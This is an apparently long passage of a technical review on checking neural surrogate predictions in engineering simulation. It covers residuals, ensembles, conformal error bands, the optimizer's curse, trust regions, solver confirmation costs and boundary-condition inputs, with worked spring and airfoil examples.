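Airflow has no comparable energy, so engineers who check a predicted flow usually have only the residual. Its size can mislead them much more than in the chain of three masses, where one pattern of error produces a residual up to 5.8 times as large as another pattern of the same size. That maximum ratio is the condition number of K. It is about 4,000 for a chain of 99 masses, and Cao and Song measured values from 4,800 to 520,000 for their plates and blocks. A smooth error over a whole part can therefore leave a residual hundreds of thousands of times smaller than a jagged error of the same size.

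Since r = −K(u − u*), an engineer could recover the error from the residual by solving a linear system with the matrix K. For a linear problem, that takes as much computation as running the solver. For nonlinear equations, *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) linearizes the equations around the prediction and solves for the error, which gives a good estimate if the prediction is close to the solution.

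Mathematicians can also prove that the error is at most a constant times the residual, but the constant is often unknown. *Direct and Indirect Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Dirichlet Boundary Control* (2026) proves such a bound but notes that only the residual part can be computed. *Variationally correct operator learning* (2025) instead rewrites the equations so that the residual and the error stay within fixed multiples of each other, though the multiples depend on the range of the problem's parameters.

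Other papers use residuals only for ranking. *Physics-Informed Residuals for Adaptive Mesh Refinement in Finite-Difference PDE Solvers* (2026) uses them to choose which mesh cells to refine and explicitly does not claim a certified error estimate. *Data-Efficient Neural Operator Training via Physics-Based Active Learning* (2026) uses residuals to choose which cases to simulate next.

A residual can also mislead when the solver's results do not satisfy the equations used for the check. This happens easily because the check often uses a coarser grid and simpler formulas than the solver. Jabbary and Ghanavati compute residuals for flow around airfoils on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which is too coarse for the thin layer of slow air along the surface, and their formula omits one turbulence term. The solver's fields had an average residual of 0.19 across 200 test cases, while a uniform flow that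 passes straight through the airfoil has a residual of exactly zero.

Adding a penalty for air that moves at the airfoil's surface did not help on this grid, because the solver's fields violated the surface condition slightly more than the uniform flow did. The uniform flow therefore scored better than the correct answer at every penalty weight.

Jabbary and Ghanavati explain when the residual is still useful with an approximation for small errors:

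residual of the prediction ≈ r₀ + Le

Here r₀ is the residual of the solver's own field, e is the surrogate's error and L is the linearised form of the equations. The residual tends to grow with the error when the error is large enough for Le to dominate, but it is a poor guide to small errors because r₀ then dominates. Some errors, such as adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere, leave the residual unchanged because Le is zero for them.

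### Ensembles

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty without using the equations. In an ensemble, they train several copies of a surrogate from different random starting points and take the standard deviation of the predictions, σ, as a sign of uncertainty. Because the copies are all fitted to the training cases, they tend to agree on designs similar to those cases and can differ more on unfamiliar ones.

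Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence when they all share a limitation. For the stiffening spring, suppose one straight line is fitted to the data between x = 0 and 0.5, and another to the data between 0.5 and 1. At x = 3 the lines predict forces of 3.07 and 3.44, which differ by only 0.37, but the true force is 5.7, so both predictions are more than 2.2 too low.

The standard deviation also has no guaranteed relation to the error, so an engineer has to use solved cases to find out how many standard deviations to allow.

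### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns past errors into a band with a known success rate. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set aside m solved cases for calibration, none of them used to train or choose the surrogate.
2. Give each case a score, such as the absolute error in its drag coefficient.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
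4. For a new case, use the prediction plus or minus that score as the band.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the engineer takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.012, every drag prediction gets a band of ±0.012.

The band is set by the 90th score because the new case brings the total to 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% probability of ranking 90 or lower, which places it within the band. This holds whatever the physics or the quality of the surrogate, although a poor surrogate will have a wide band.

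The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases per set, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With fewer than nine cases, k is larger than m, so no finite band can guarantee 90%.

The coverage is also an average over new cases, so the method only partly solves the problem with average errors. A band that held for every ordinary car and failed for every unusual one would still have 90% coverage if a tenth of the cars were unusual. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that fixed-width bands often understate the uncertainty of hard cases. Engineers can widen the band where the surrogate is less certain by dividing each error by the ensemble's σ before sorting, then using the prediction ± qσ, where q is the chosen score.

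Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, tested error bands on the DrivAerML saloons. Their surrogate's own 90% intervals for the drag coefficient contained the solver's value for only 84% of 50 test cars. Calibration raised this to 94%, with an average interval of about ±0.011, or roughly 4% of a typical drag coefficient.

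For surface pressure, they first pooled the errors from every point on every calibration car. The resulting bands covered 90.1% of the points in the test set, but coverage was below 90% on 19 of the 50 cars, and about 85% or lower on the worst few. They then gave each calibration car a single score, the scaled error that 90% of its points did not exceed, and applied the conformal rule to those scores, aiming to cover at least 90% of the points on nine cars in ten. Coverage was then below 90% on only 4 of the 50 cars, and the average band was about 13% wider.

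Even on a car that meets this target, up to a tenth of the points can lie outside the band, and they may include the points that matter most to the engineer. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) similarly warns that its guarantee applies to each point separately and not to the whole field at once.

### When new cases are not exchangeable

The coverage guarantee no longer holds if the new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) lists exchangeability among the conditions the method generally needs, and a new body type or operating condition violates this condition. The new score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, so the true coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%.

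An error band can fail badly outside the range it was calibrated on. For the straight line fitted to the stiffening spring between x = 0 and x = 1, a 90% band calibrated on many points in that range is about ±0.017. No point beyond x = 1 lies inside the band, and at x = 3 the line's error is 2.45, more than 140 times the band's half-width.

If the next base shape is a random draw, as the argument for family splits assumes, an engineer can restore the guarantee by calibrating on one score from each withheld base shape. A 90% band then needs at least nine withheld base shapes. The three body types in DrivAerNet++ are too few. With the 12 base cars that PhysicsX withheld, the largest score would set the band.

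### How well the residual ranked predicted flows

Jabbary and Ghanavati tested the residual and the error bands on AirfRANS, a public collection of about 1,000 simulated flows around airfoils. They trained several kinds of surrogate on 800 of the flows and computed the average residual of each predicted field for the other 200. They also tested on new ranges of flow conditions and on slow, smooth flow around circles, squares and diamonds from a second dataset. The table gives the rank correlation between a prediction's residual and its true error.

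| Surrogate | Test cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-based | Airfoils, random split | 0.40 |
| Transolver | Airfoils, random split | 0.61 |
| MeshGraphNet | Airfoils, random split | 0.85 |
| Grid-based | Airfoils, new range of Reynolds numbers | 0.75 |
| Grid-based | Airfoils, new range of angles of attack | 0.31 |
| Grid-based | Blunt bodies, largest ones withheld | 0.77 |

Transolver was the most accurate of the surrogates. The correlation was higher for MeshGraphNet partly because its errors varied more, which made them easier to rank. The correlation was positive in every test but lowest for new angles of attack, where an engineer would particularly want a warning.

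The study tested whether a correlation of about 0.6 is useful in practice by trying to detect the worst tenth of the predictions, which were averages of five Transolver models. The measure of success was the probability that a case from the worst tenth has a higher score than a case from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.87 for the residual, 0.89 for the spread of the five models, and 0.91 for the two combined. Rejecting the tenth of cases with the highest combined scores lowered the average error of the rest from 0.40% to 0.35%. This was 91% of the reduction possible with perfect knowledge of the errors, compared with 67% for the residual alone.

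The residual check took about a millisecond, compared with almost four seconds for the prediction and its correction. Running five models took about ten seconds. For a team with only one trained surrogate, checking the residual therefore adds almost no computing time.

The paper says the residual shows where a prediction is wrong. Its results support using the residual to pick out bad predictions from a set, but give much weaker support for using it to find the bad region within one flow. Across the cells of a single field, the rank correlation between residual and error was only about 0.2, and averaging over patches of 16 by 16 cells raised it to 0.32.

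### A band with the right coverage but little information

Jabbary and Ghanavati calibrated 90% bands for Transolver's pressure predictions on 100 cases and tested them on another 100. Coverage averaged 90.2% over three training runs.

These bands had nearly the same width everywhere. To estimate σ, the researchers left dropout on and repeated each prediction, but the repeated predictions hardly differed, so σ had to be scaled by a multiplier q of about 1.6 billion during calibration. The resulting bands had the correct coverage, but an engineer could not have used them to tell a good prediction from a bad one.

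The multiplier was 2.35 when σ was the spread of five separately trained models, and the bands were wider where the models disagreed. Coverage was 0.915 on the original split and averaged 0.899 over 20 random splits. With only two models, the multiplier rose to about 10, because two predictions can agree by chance.

They also calibrated error bands for the grid-based surrogate on ordinary cases and applied them to the new Reynolds numbers and angles of attack. Coverage stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 because the estimated σ increased with the errors. They stress that no theory guarantees this, and σ may not increase enough under another kind of change, as with the two straight lines fitted to the spring.

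Gopakumar and colleagues instead use the equation residual as the conformal score. Calibration then needs no solver results, but the guarantee covers only the size of the residual, not the size of the prediction's error.

### The cylinder test

In a more extreme test, Jabbary and Ghanavati applied the Transolver model trained on airfoils to a cylinder. The prediction was visibly wrong because the predicted air did not stop at the cylinder's surface. After adjusting for differences in speed, the residual far from the cylinder was about seven times as high as for well-predicted airfoils. A residual threshold set on airfoils could have flagged this case.

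The residual was also high in a ring around the cylinder, but this ring comes from the way the check handles walls, not from the failed prediction. Well-predicted airfoils had a similar ring, with a residual about 23 times as high near the body as far away, compared with 18 times for the cylinder. The test covered a single shape and had no solver result for it, so it shows that the residual can react to an unfamiliar shape, but not how closely it follows the error there.

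### Lowering the residual did not lower the error

Even if a high residual indicates a bad prediction, lowering the residual may not make the prediction more accurate. Jabbary and Ghanavati found that the error and the residual can move in opposite directions. They trained a second network to correct the grid-based surrogate's predictions towards the solver's fields, and applied it repeatedly. After three rounds, the mean squared velocity error had fallen from 3.92 to 2.29, while the residual had risen from 0.11 to 0.54.

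This experiment lowered the error and tracked the residual, so it doesn't directly test whether lowering the residual also lowers the error. A comparison of training methods comes closer to testing that. The grid-based surrogate's velocity error was 43% lower when it was trained without a penalty for violating the equations than with one, but its surface pressure error doubled.

The residual can be useful for ranking a surrogate's predictions across different flows, because difficult flows tend to have both larger residuals and larger errors. It can still be a poor target for improving the prediction of a single flow. The solver's own field has a residual well above zero, so the candidate field with the lowest residual may be too smooth. One of the surrogates tested produced fields with lower residuals than the solver's in 160 of 200 cases.

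For the same reason, an engineer should not choose between two flow surrogates by their residuals. In this experiment, the corrected predictions had larger residuals than the uncorrected ones, even though they were more accurate. A rejection threshold set for one surrogate also does not carry over to another.

The residual was useful for screening corrections to Transolver's predictions. A correction was accepted only if it did not raise the residual, and was halved if it did. The accepted step lowered the true error in 89% of cases. The corrections came from a network trained on the solver's fields, so this result does not show how much of the improvement came from the residual check.

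### Why a model trained on the equations still needs a solver test

Some surrogates are trained on the equations alone, without solver results. In *PI-GINOT*, Dean and Bahtiri (2026) trained one for dog-bone specimens, the flat bars with a narrow middle that laboratories pull apart to test materials. They generated 256 shapes and adjusted the model until its predicted stresses nearly balanced at thousands of points in each shape.

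They still ran a finite-element code on eight further specimens, because a low training loss is "not sufficient evidence of predictive accuracy in mechanics". The loss depends on where the points lie and how much weight each equation gets, so it can fall while the stresses remain wrong in a region with few points. On the eight specimens, the displacement errors were 2% to 7%, but the stress errors were 10% to 48%.

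Their results can also be used to test how well a solver-free check would have predicted those errors. In a bar under tension, the total force through every cross-section must be the same, so any variation in the predicted force along the bar is an error. Across the eight specimens, this variation has a rank correlation of about 0.69 with the stress error, similar to the residual's performance on airfoils. But two specimens with almost the same variation, 4.2% and 4.1%, had stress errors of 14% and 47%. Training also penalised this variation, which may have made it a weaker predictor of error than it would be for a model trained only on solver results.

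## The case for confirming results with the solver

Residuals and error bands can show which predictions to doubt, but they don't give the correct values. Some engineers therefore use a surrogate to find promising designs but require the solver to confirm any result on which a decision rests. For example, *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) used a surrogate to scan 561 design points for a hypersonic vehicle in 220 seconds, which would have taken CFD about 12 million core-hours. The paper still recommends running the solver on the few tens of designs with the best trade-offs, and says the surrogate is best used to decide where to run the solver.

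The rule matters most in design optimisation, because an optimiser tends to select designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

### How an optimiser finds the surrogate's errors

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, a benchmark for wing design, explain this with a short formula. For candidate design i,

sᵢ = yᵢ + εᵢ

where yᵢ is the solver's score, sᵢ is the surrogate's score and εᵢ is the surrogate's error, which averages zero over randomly chosen designs. A design can have the highest predicted score because it is good or because its error is large and favourable, and usually both contribute. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, and it is the same bias that makes the lowest of many validation errors too low.

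Suppose the true lift-to-drag ratios of 1,000 candidate wings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the surrogate's errors are independent of them and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the wing with the highest prediction will have a predicted ratio 7.2 above the mean, but 1.4 of that is error, so its true ratio will be 5.8 above. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead, the selected wing's predicted ratio will average 9.2 above the mean and its true ratio only 4.6 above, so the less accurate surrogate leads the engineer to choose a worse wing and expect more from it.

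A random held-out test doesn't reveal this bias, because nobody selected the test designs for their predicted performance. The bias can be larger than in this example, because errors tend to grow with distance from the training designs and optimisers often move away from those designs.

### Solver checks on optimised designs

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports errors for NeuralFoil, a surrogate trained on the quick airfoil solver XFoil. Its average drag error is as low as 0.37% when air follows the surface smoothly, and 2.0% after the airfoil stalls. In a search for the airfoil with the highest lift-to-drag ratio, the surrogate and XFoil differed by about 9% at the best design and by up to 18% at others tried during the search. Part of the increase comes from dividing lift by drag, which can amplify errors in both. In a task that averaged over several flight conditions,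 the difference was at most 2.67%.

The same benchmark includes a search for low-drag cars. Every optimiser found cars with very low predicted drag, but the shapes were visibly unrealistic, with drooping rear ends.

Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, also used NeuralFoil, to optimise a small glider's wing together with its flight path. NeuralFoil gives a confidence score for each prediction, and they normally required it to stay above 0.6 near the flight path. When they removed this requirement for a short landing, the predicted value of the objective being minimised fell by 17%, but the upper surface of the new wing section crossed the lower one. XFoil failed to converge at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and the median error at the rest was 13%, compared with 3.5% when the requirement was in place.

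In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), each method optimised 20 cars for a predicted drag reduction of 30%, but the reduction computed by the solver did not match this target. The methods may have exploited errors in the surrogate, but the difference could also come from friction, which the solver included and the surrogate's pressure-drag prediction did not. *HFORD* (2026) describes the same problem in microwave circuit components. It uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where a surrogate has good held-out accuracy but the solver shows that its optimum is wrong.

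In some design searches, the surrogate's errors are too small to change the conclusion. In *CANTO* (2026), the optimised designs had 4.4% to 20.5% less drag in CFD than the best comparable designs in the dataset, and the surrogate's predictions were all within 2.2% of the CFD results. The smallest improvement was twice the largest error, so the surrogate's predictions would have been enough to identify every design correctly as an improvement, but the engineers had to run the solver to find out how large the errors were.

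### Trust regions

Optimisation researchers had a systematic answer to this problem before neural surrogates became common. In the late 1990s, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, proposed letting the optimiser use an approximate model only within a certain distance of the current design. This neighbourhood is the trust region. After each proposed step, the engineer runs the solver on the new design and computes

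r = [f(x) − f(x + s)] / [f(x) − a(x + s)]

Here f is the solver's value of the quantity to minimise, a is the surrogate's value, x is the current design and s is the step. The numerator is the actual improvement and the denominator is the improvement the surrogate predicted.

The simplest version accepts any step that lowers f. Others, including the one in *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026), accept a step only if r exceeds a chosen threshold. The ratio also sets the size of the next region. With typical settings, the region shrinks if r is below 0.10, grows if r is above 0.75 and otherwise stays about the same. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) explains that the region shrinks because the surrogate may be more accurate in a smaller one.

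Alexandrov and colleagues require the surrogate to match the solver's value and slope at the current design. An engineer can meet this requirement by adding a linear correction to the surrogate. Under mild further conditions, the search then converges to a local optimum of the solver's objective, or at least a stationary point, even if the surrogate is poor farther from the current design.

The stiffening spring gives a worked step. Suppose that each unit of stretch is worth 2.2 and each unit of force costs 1, so the engineer wants to minimise

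f(x) = x + 0.1x³ − 2.2x = 0.1x³ − 1.2x

The true minimum is at x = 2. The straight line fitted between 0 and 1 predicts a cost of −0.02 − 1.11x, which keeps falling as x grows, so an unrestricted optimiser would stretch the spring as far as it could.

Suppose the search starts at x = 1 with a trust region of radius 2. The solver gives a value of −1.1 and a slope of −0.9 there, so the corrected surrogate is −1.1 − 0.9(x − 1).

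| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 2 | 1 |
| Proposed stretch | 3 | 2 |
| Predicted improvement | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Actual improvement | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Ratio r | −0.11 | 0.56 |
| Result | Reject the step and halve the radius | Accept the step and keep the radius |

At x = 2 the solver's slope is zero, so the search ends at the true minimum. The surrogate mispredicted both steps, but the solver check ruled out the harmful one.

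The method finds a local optimum, which may not be the best design overall. It also needs the solver's gradients, or approximations to them, and the solver must return an answer for every proposed design.

### When the solver returns no answer

A solver check often fails to return a result. In WingBench, 4,009 of 6,629 requests for a CFD result produced no score, mostly because the program could not build a mesh or the flow calculation stopped early. Such a failure leaves the engineer without confirmation, but it doesn't prove that the wing is physically impossible, since another mesh or a longer time limit might have worked.

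Yang and colleagues gave several search methods 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 CFD evaluations per run. One method finished its surrogate search and then ran CFD on the 32 highest-scoring wings. Only 9 of its 30 runs ended with a wing that CFD could score. A second method used the CFD results to order its tests of a fixed shortlist and also succeeded in 9 runs. A third used the same kind of search but let each CFD result influence which wings it proposed next, and succeeded in 26.

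The wings from the successful runs of the first method were slightly better than those of the third, with an average lift-to-drag ratio of 33.2 against 33.0 at the middle load, but the first average comes from only four runs. For a team that needs a usable wing, running CFD during the search helped mainly by letting the search leave regions where CFD kept failing.

### Starting the solver from the surrogate's prediction

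An engineer can also use the surrogate to make the solver faster. A solver usually starts from a simple guess, such as air moving at the same speed everywhere. If it starts from the surrogate's predicted field instead, it may have less to correct.

Newton's method suits this because it converges quickly from a good starting point. It replaces the equations with a linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats. Suppose an engineer wants the stretch at which the spring's force is 5.7. The true answer is 3, but the straight line gives 5.25, which is 75% too high. Starting from 5.25, Newton's method gives 3.74, 3.11 and 3.003. Starting from zero takes one more step to get about as close. The starting point matters more in airflow problems, because Newton's method can stall or diverge from a poor one.

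Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*, tested this on 16,399 flows around 3,405 airfoils. They took the airfoils from intermediate designs in optimisation runs, so the test contains the kinds of shape an optimiser generates. Of the test shapes, 99.6% were farther from their nearest neighbours among the supercritical training airfoils than 99% of those training airfoils were from theirs.

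The surrogate alone was often too inaccurate for design work on these shapes. Its 95th-percentile error was 0.056 in the lift coefficient and 0.0047 in the drag coefficient, or 47 drag counts (one count is 0.0001). After the solver corrected the predictions, the 95th-percentile drag error was about 0.02 counts.

The solver reached its convergence target within 12 seconds in 96.75% of cases. It reports whether it has converged, so an engineer knows which cases need more work. All the test flows already had converged reference solutions, so the test excluded flows that the solver cannot handle at all, and the share could be lower in a live search.

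In 200 matched cases, starting the solver from the surrogate's prediction instead of a uniform flow reduced the median solver time by a factor of 5.8. A surrogate trained on only about 1,000 flows still cut the time to convergence from 10.1 seconds to 2.9. Starting from the solved flow of the nearest training case took 9.2 seconds, so reusing the flow around a similar airfoil does not explain the surrogate's speedup. On 60 three-dimensional wings, the median time fell from 472 seconds to 89.

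With this method, a poor prediction makes the solver run longer but normally doesn't change the converged answer. The solver computes the residual on its own mesh with its own equations, and it continues until the residual is tiny. This avoids the main weakness of the coarse residual checks on AirfRANS, where even the correct flow had a large residual.

### Effects on the final design

Lei and colleagues then ran complete optimisations of an airfoil operating near the speed of sound, comparing a search that used only the surrogate with one that corrected the surrogate's prediction for every candidate. Among the designs they checked, the average drag discrepancy was 2.92 counts for the surrogate and 0.24 after correction. Yet the final airfoils from the surrogate-only search had on average 14 counts more drag than those from the corrected search. Running the solver on the surrogate-only search's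 final airfoil would have given its true drag without showing that a better airfoil existed.

A small error can also matter near a design limit. One candidate's predicted pitching moment of −0.09181 satisfied the limit of −0.092, but the solver's value of −0.09226, which differed by only about 0.5%, did not.

The second task was to design an airfoil for a Mars aircraft, which was far outside the training data. The surrogate predicted a negative drag coefficient for one candidate, which is physically impossible. Four of six surrogate-only runs still produced designs that passed a solver check, compared with all six corrected runs. The corrected runs had an average lift-to-drag ratio of 27.9, compared with 28.1 for a search that used the ordinary solver throughout.

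Tang, Lei and Zhang (2026), in *Residual-Guided Multi-Step Conditional Generation for Fast Airfoil Flow Field Prediction*, tried to repair predictions without running the solver. Their program finds the parts of the field with the largest residuals, and a second network predicts those parts again from the rest of the field. A third network does the same around shock waves. The program repeats this until the residual stops falling.

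They also took their test airfoils from an optimisation run. The repairs took about 0.25 seconds per case and lowered the field error by 30%, the lift error by 59% and the drag error by 41%. Some shock waves were still in the wrong place, and the average drag error was still about 17 counts, more than the 14 counts that separated the final designs in the other experiment. The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different surrogates and solvers. Still, repairs of this quality seem more useful for early screening than for choosing between nearly equal designs.

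### Training on the confirming runs

Each confirming run gives the engineer a new solved case for improving the surrogate. Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, tested this on two soft structures that bend in a magnetic field, a positioning platform and a wishbone-shaped gripper. Their surrogate was a neural operator, a network that learns to predict a whole field from the inputs to a simulation. They trained it on 200 finite-element simulations of each structure, then made the material softer and the loads larger than in training.

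They scaled the error so that 1 is the largest acceptable value. The table gives the median error when they chose the simulations for retraining at random.

| Structure | Original conditions | New conditions, before retraining | New conditions, after 16 more simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0.008 | 1.147 | 0.144 |
| Gripper | 0.140 | 5.097 | 0.803 |

The retrained models that passed the study's validation checks stayed accurate under the original conditions. The retraining used equal numbers of old and new cases, which probably helped.

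The researchers used the surrogate to help choose a magnetic field that would move the structure to a target position. For each new condition, they ran the finite-element code on four candidate fields and used the surrogate for others if an error estimate was low enough. Retraining improved these choices. For the platform, the median choice became as good as the best available, although some choices were still worse.

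Making the models more accurate did not make the error estimate a reliable basis for accepting predictions. The estimate combined the equation residual, the solution of one linearised problem, and the distance from the available data. Before retraining, it rejected 8 of the 9 platform predictions that were accurate enough under the new conditions and accepted 1 of the 21 that were not. After the gripper model was retrained on simulations chosen with the help of the estimate, the estimate accepted at least one inaccurate prediction from each of the model's five versions under the mildest new condition. One retrained model was accurate on all 30 ordinary test cases, but the estimate accepted only 12 of its predictions.

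Jha and colleagues refitted the error estimate after each update, so an outdated estimate doesn't explain these failures. An engineer who retrains a surrogate therefore needs to test its acceptance rule separately. The study also found no general advantage in using the error estimate to choose which cases to simulate rather than choosing them at random.

### What confirmation costs

Let c be the cost of a surrogate prediction as a fraction of a solver run, and p the share of cases that still go to the solver. The average cost per case is c + p solver runs, so

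speed-up = 1 / (c + p)

If a prediction takes 0.1% of the time of a solver run, the surrogate alone is 1,000 times as fast as the solver. If 10% of cases are also run through the solver, the overall speed-up is 1/0.101, or about 10.

| Share of cases sent to the solver | Speed-up when c = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

If 10% of cases are sent to the solver, a surrogate ten times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 9.9 to 10.0. Reducing that share to 5% would nearly double the speed-up. Once a surrogate is this fast, a reliable way to decide which predictions to accept saves more time than a faster network.

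The check also takes computing time. For the platform, four finite-element runs for 41 candidate fields give p ≈ 10%. The error estimate needs one linear solve per prediction, while a finite-element run needs at least 16. If a run needs three solves at each of its 16 load steps, the check alone takes about 2% of the computation of a run and lowers the speed-up from about 10 to 8.2. Jha and colleagues did not measure the complete process and do not claim an overall speed-up.

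Generating training data also reduces the speed-up. If a team runs 1,000 simulations to train a surrogate and then uses it on 10,000 designs, training adds 0.1 solver runs per design. If the team also confirms 10% of the designs with the solver, counting the training runs lowers the speed-up from about 10 to 5.

Starting the solver from the model's prediction recovers some of the speed lost by confirming results. If this makes the solver k times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(c + p/k), where c is the model's run time as a fraction of the solver's normal run time and p is the share of cases sent to the solver. With k = 5.8, the speed-up is about 55 when 10% of cases go to the solver and about 5.8 when all of them do.

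Lei and colleagues measured this trade-off by ranking the 32 new designs in each round with the surrogate and solving only the top four. Including the 64 starting designs, they solved 264 designs instead of 1,664. The search took 0.82 hours, compared with 14.12 for the ordinary solver, a 17-fold speed-up. The final airfoils had 2.7 counts more drag than when they corrected every candidate. By the formula, the speed-up would be about 40-fold. It was probably smaller because the surrogate itself takes time to run and some processors sit idle when only four designs need solving.

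### Where a surrogate can be used alone

Advocates of using surrogates alone reply that settling for a tenfold speed-up gives up most of the benefit. A designer who changes a car's roofline on screen wants to see the new pressures at once, and waiting an hour for one change in ten would interrupt the work. Some searches would take too long to be practical. Affinita and colleagues estimate that their glider optimisation needs the wing's aerodynamic forces about 10 million times. A solver that took one second for each calculation would need almost four months. They used the surrogate throughout the search and XFoil only to rescore the final designs.

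A surrogate can be used without solver confirmation for sketching, discarding clearly poor designs and exploring a familiar design space, where the differences of interest are much larger than its error. A wrong prediction there usually does little harm, because the team will look at the surviving designs again.

The argument for skipping the solver to save time is much weaker for the few results that a team will act on. A final car design needs perhaps one more simulation, which takes about 370 processor hours, the average for DrivAerNet++. That is little compared with the cost of building the wrong car, and the surrogate still makes the thousands of earlier predictions at full speed. The solver is also needed when a design's margin to a safety or performance limit is smaller than the surrogate's likely error, or when an optimiser has moved beyond the training designs.

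In a long optimisation, a team should also run the solver on a few leading designs in each round and use the results to guide the next round. The wing and airfoil experiments both suggest that waiting until the end can produce an unusable design, or a sound one that is worse than the search could have found.

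## Whether accuracy carries over to new loads, materials and boundary conditions

A surrogate can fail under a new load, material or airflow because its training cases included nothing similar, or because its inputs leave out something that affects the answer. Training on more varied simulations can help with the first problem but not the second, where cases with different answers can have the same inputs.

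### When the inputs do not determine the answer

Suppose that a surrogate receives only the shape of a car. In half of its training simulations the air comes from the front at 30 metres per second, and in the other half it comes from behind at the same speed. Far from the car, the correct velocity is then either 30 or −30. A prediction v has an average squared error of

½(v − 30)² + ½(v + 30)² = v² + 900

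which is lowest at v = 0. The best possible surrogate therefore predicts still air, which is never correct. A larger network or more simulations of the same kind would lead to the same prediction.

If a model's inputs leave out something that affects the answer, training on squared error generally pushes its prediction towards the average of the possible correct answers. Shikhman (2026), in *One Operator to Rule Them All?*, tested this on the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, the steady temperature of a plate with heat sources in it. Shikhman varied the sources and the conditions on the plate's four edges, then trained one surrogate with the edge conditions as inputs and another without them. The relative L2 error was 0.078 with the edge conditions and 1.00 without them, which is no better than predicting zero. For one set of sources, the prediction of the surrogate without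 edge conditions closely matched the average of the solutions over many random edge conditions.

A surrogate with complete inputs was still much less accurate on edge conditions outside its training range. Its error rose from 0.078 to 0.489 when Shikhman raised the average edge values and made the heat flow through the edges vary more. A surrogate trained on the new conditions had an error of 0.601 on the old ones. Both surrogates had all the information the solver uses, so these failures come from a lack of variety in training. Shikhman trained each surrogate only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

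Many surrogates have no input for the type of boundary condition. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) adds one by converting every type into a common form before making the prediction.

### AeroZoo's inputs and splits

AeroZoo, which Sharpe and colleagues released in November 2026, allows the same comparison for realistic airflow. Its 3,815 flow problems combine bodies from seven families, including random blobs, cars, aircraft and machine parts, with eight kinds of enclosure. The enclosures include boxes, spheres, half-spheres and ducts. In some boxes the air leaves opposite the inlet, in others it leaves through a neighbouring side, and in others a second inlet blows across the first. The bodies range from 2 centimetres to 20 metres, and each case is randomly rotated so that the air has no usual direction.

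A surrogate may use only the inputs that the solver receives. These are the surfaces around the air (inlets, outlets, and walls with or without friction), the values prescribed on them, and the fluid's viscosity and density. Sharpe and colleagues withhold the reference length they use for scoring because the choice of length is a convention of the dataset rather than part of the physics. For a wing, it could be either the span or the distance from front to back.

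The benchmark uses the 2,816 problems whose time-averaged flow had settled, and it has 22 fixed splits. Three are random, with training sets of different sizes. Nine withhold one or more kinds of enclosure, seven withhold a family of bodies, and three withhold a range of Reynolds numbers or a pattern of wall types on the body. The main random split has 2,011 training, 290 validation and 515 test problems.

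The velocity error is the root-mean-square error over the whole volume of air, as a percentage of the inlet speed. Assuming that the air moves everywhere as it does at the inlet gives an error of 44.0%, and a surrogate should at least do better than that.

| Surrogate | Information about the boundaries | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Transolver | Distance to walls with friction | 61.7% |
| Transolver | The same, plus the direction from inlet to outlet | 30.6% |
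| GeoTransolver | Distance to walls with friction | 89.8% |
| GeoTransolver | All boundary conditions | 15.2% |
| ISLA | All boundary conditions | 8.2% |

GeoTransolver extends Transolver by giving the network more information about the geometry. Adding the boundary conditions as inputs cut its error to about a sixth. ISLA is the most accurate surrogate in the comparison, and its developer, Peter Sharpe, is also a lead author of AeroZoo.

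### Which boundary information matters

Sharpe and colleagues removed parts of the boundary information and retrained GeoTransolver to find out which parts it needs. The table gives the velocity error over all test problems and in three kinds of box.

| Boundary information | All problems | Outlet opposite inlet | Outlet beside inlet | Two inlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15.5% | 4.1% | 26.3% | 40.8% |
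| Types of boundary, without values | 19.2% | 5.1% | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| Average inlet velocity only | 20.2% | 4.4% | 49.9% | 50.4% |
| Positions of the boundaries only | 51.9% | 12.1% | 95.5% | 113.0% |

Given only the positions, the surrogate was less accurate than assuming uniform flow. Adding the boundary types recovered most of the accuracy, probably because the surrogate works with speeds already divided by the inlet speed. In a box with one inlet, the prescribed values add little once the surrogate has the inlet's location. In a box with two inlets, the speed at the second can be half or one and a half times the speed at the first, and the boundary types are the same in both cases.

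Engineers often describe the airflow to a surrogate model by a single speed and direction. That is enough for a car on an open road, but not always for a part inside a ventilated housing. The average inlet velocity works well if the housing's outlet is opposite its inlet, but it does not specify where the air leaves if the outlet is on a neighbouring side.

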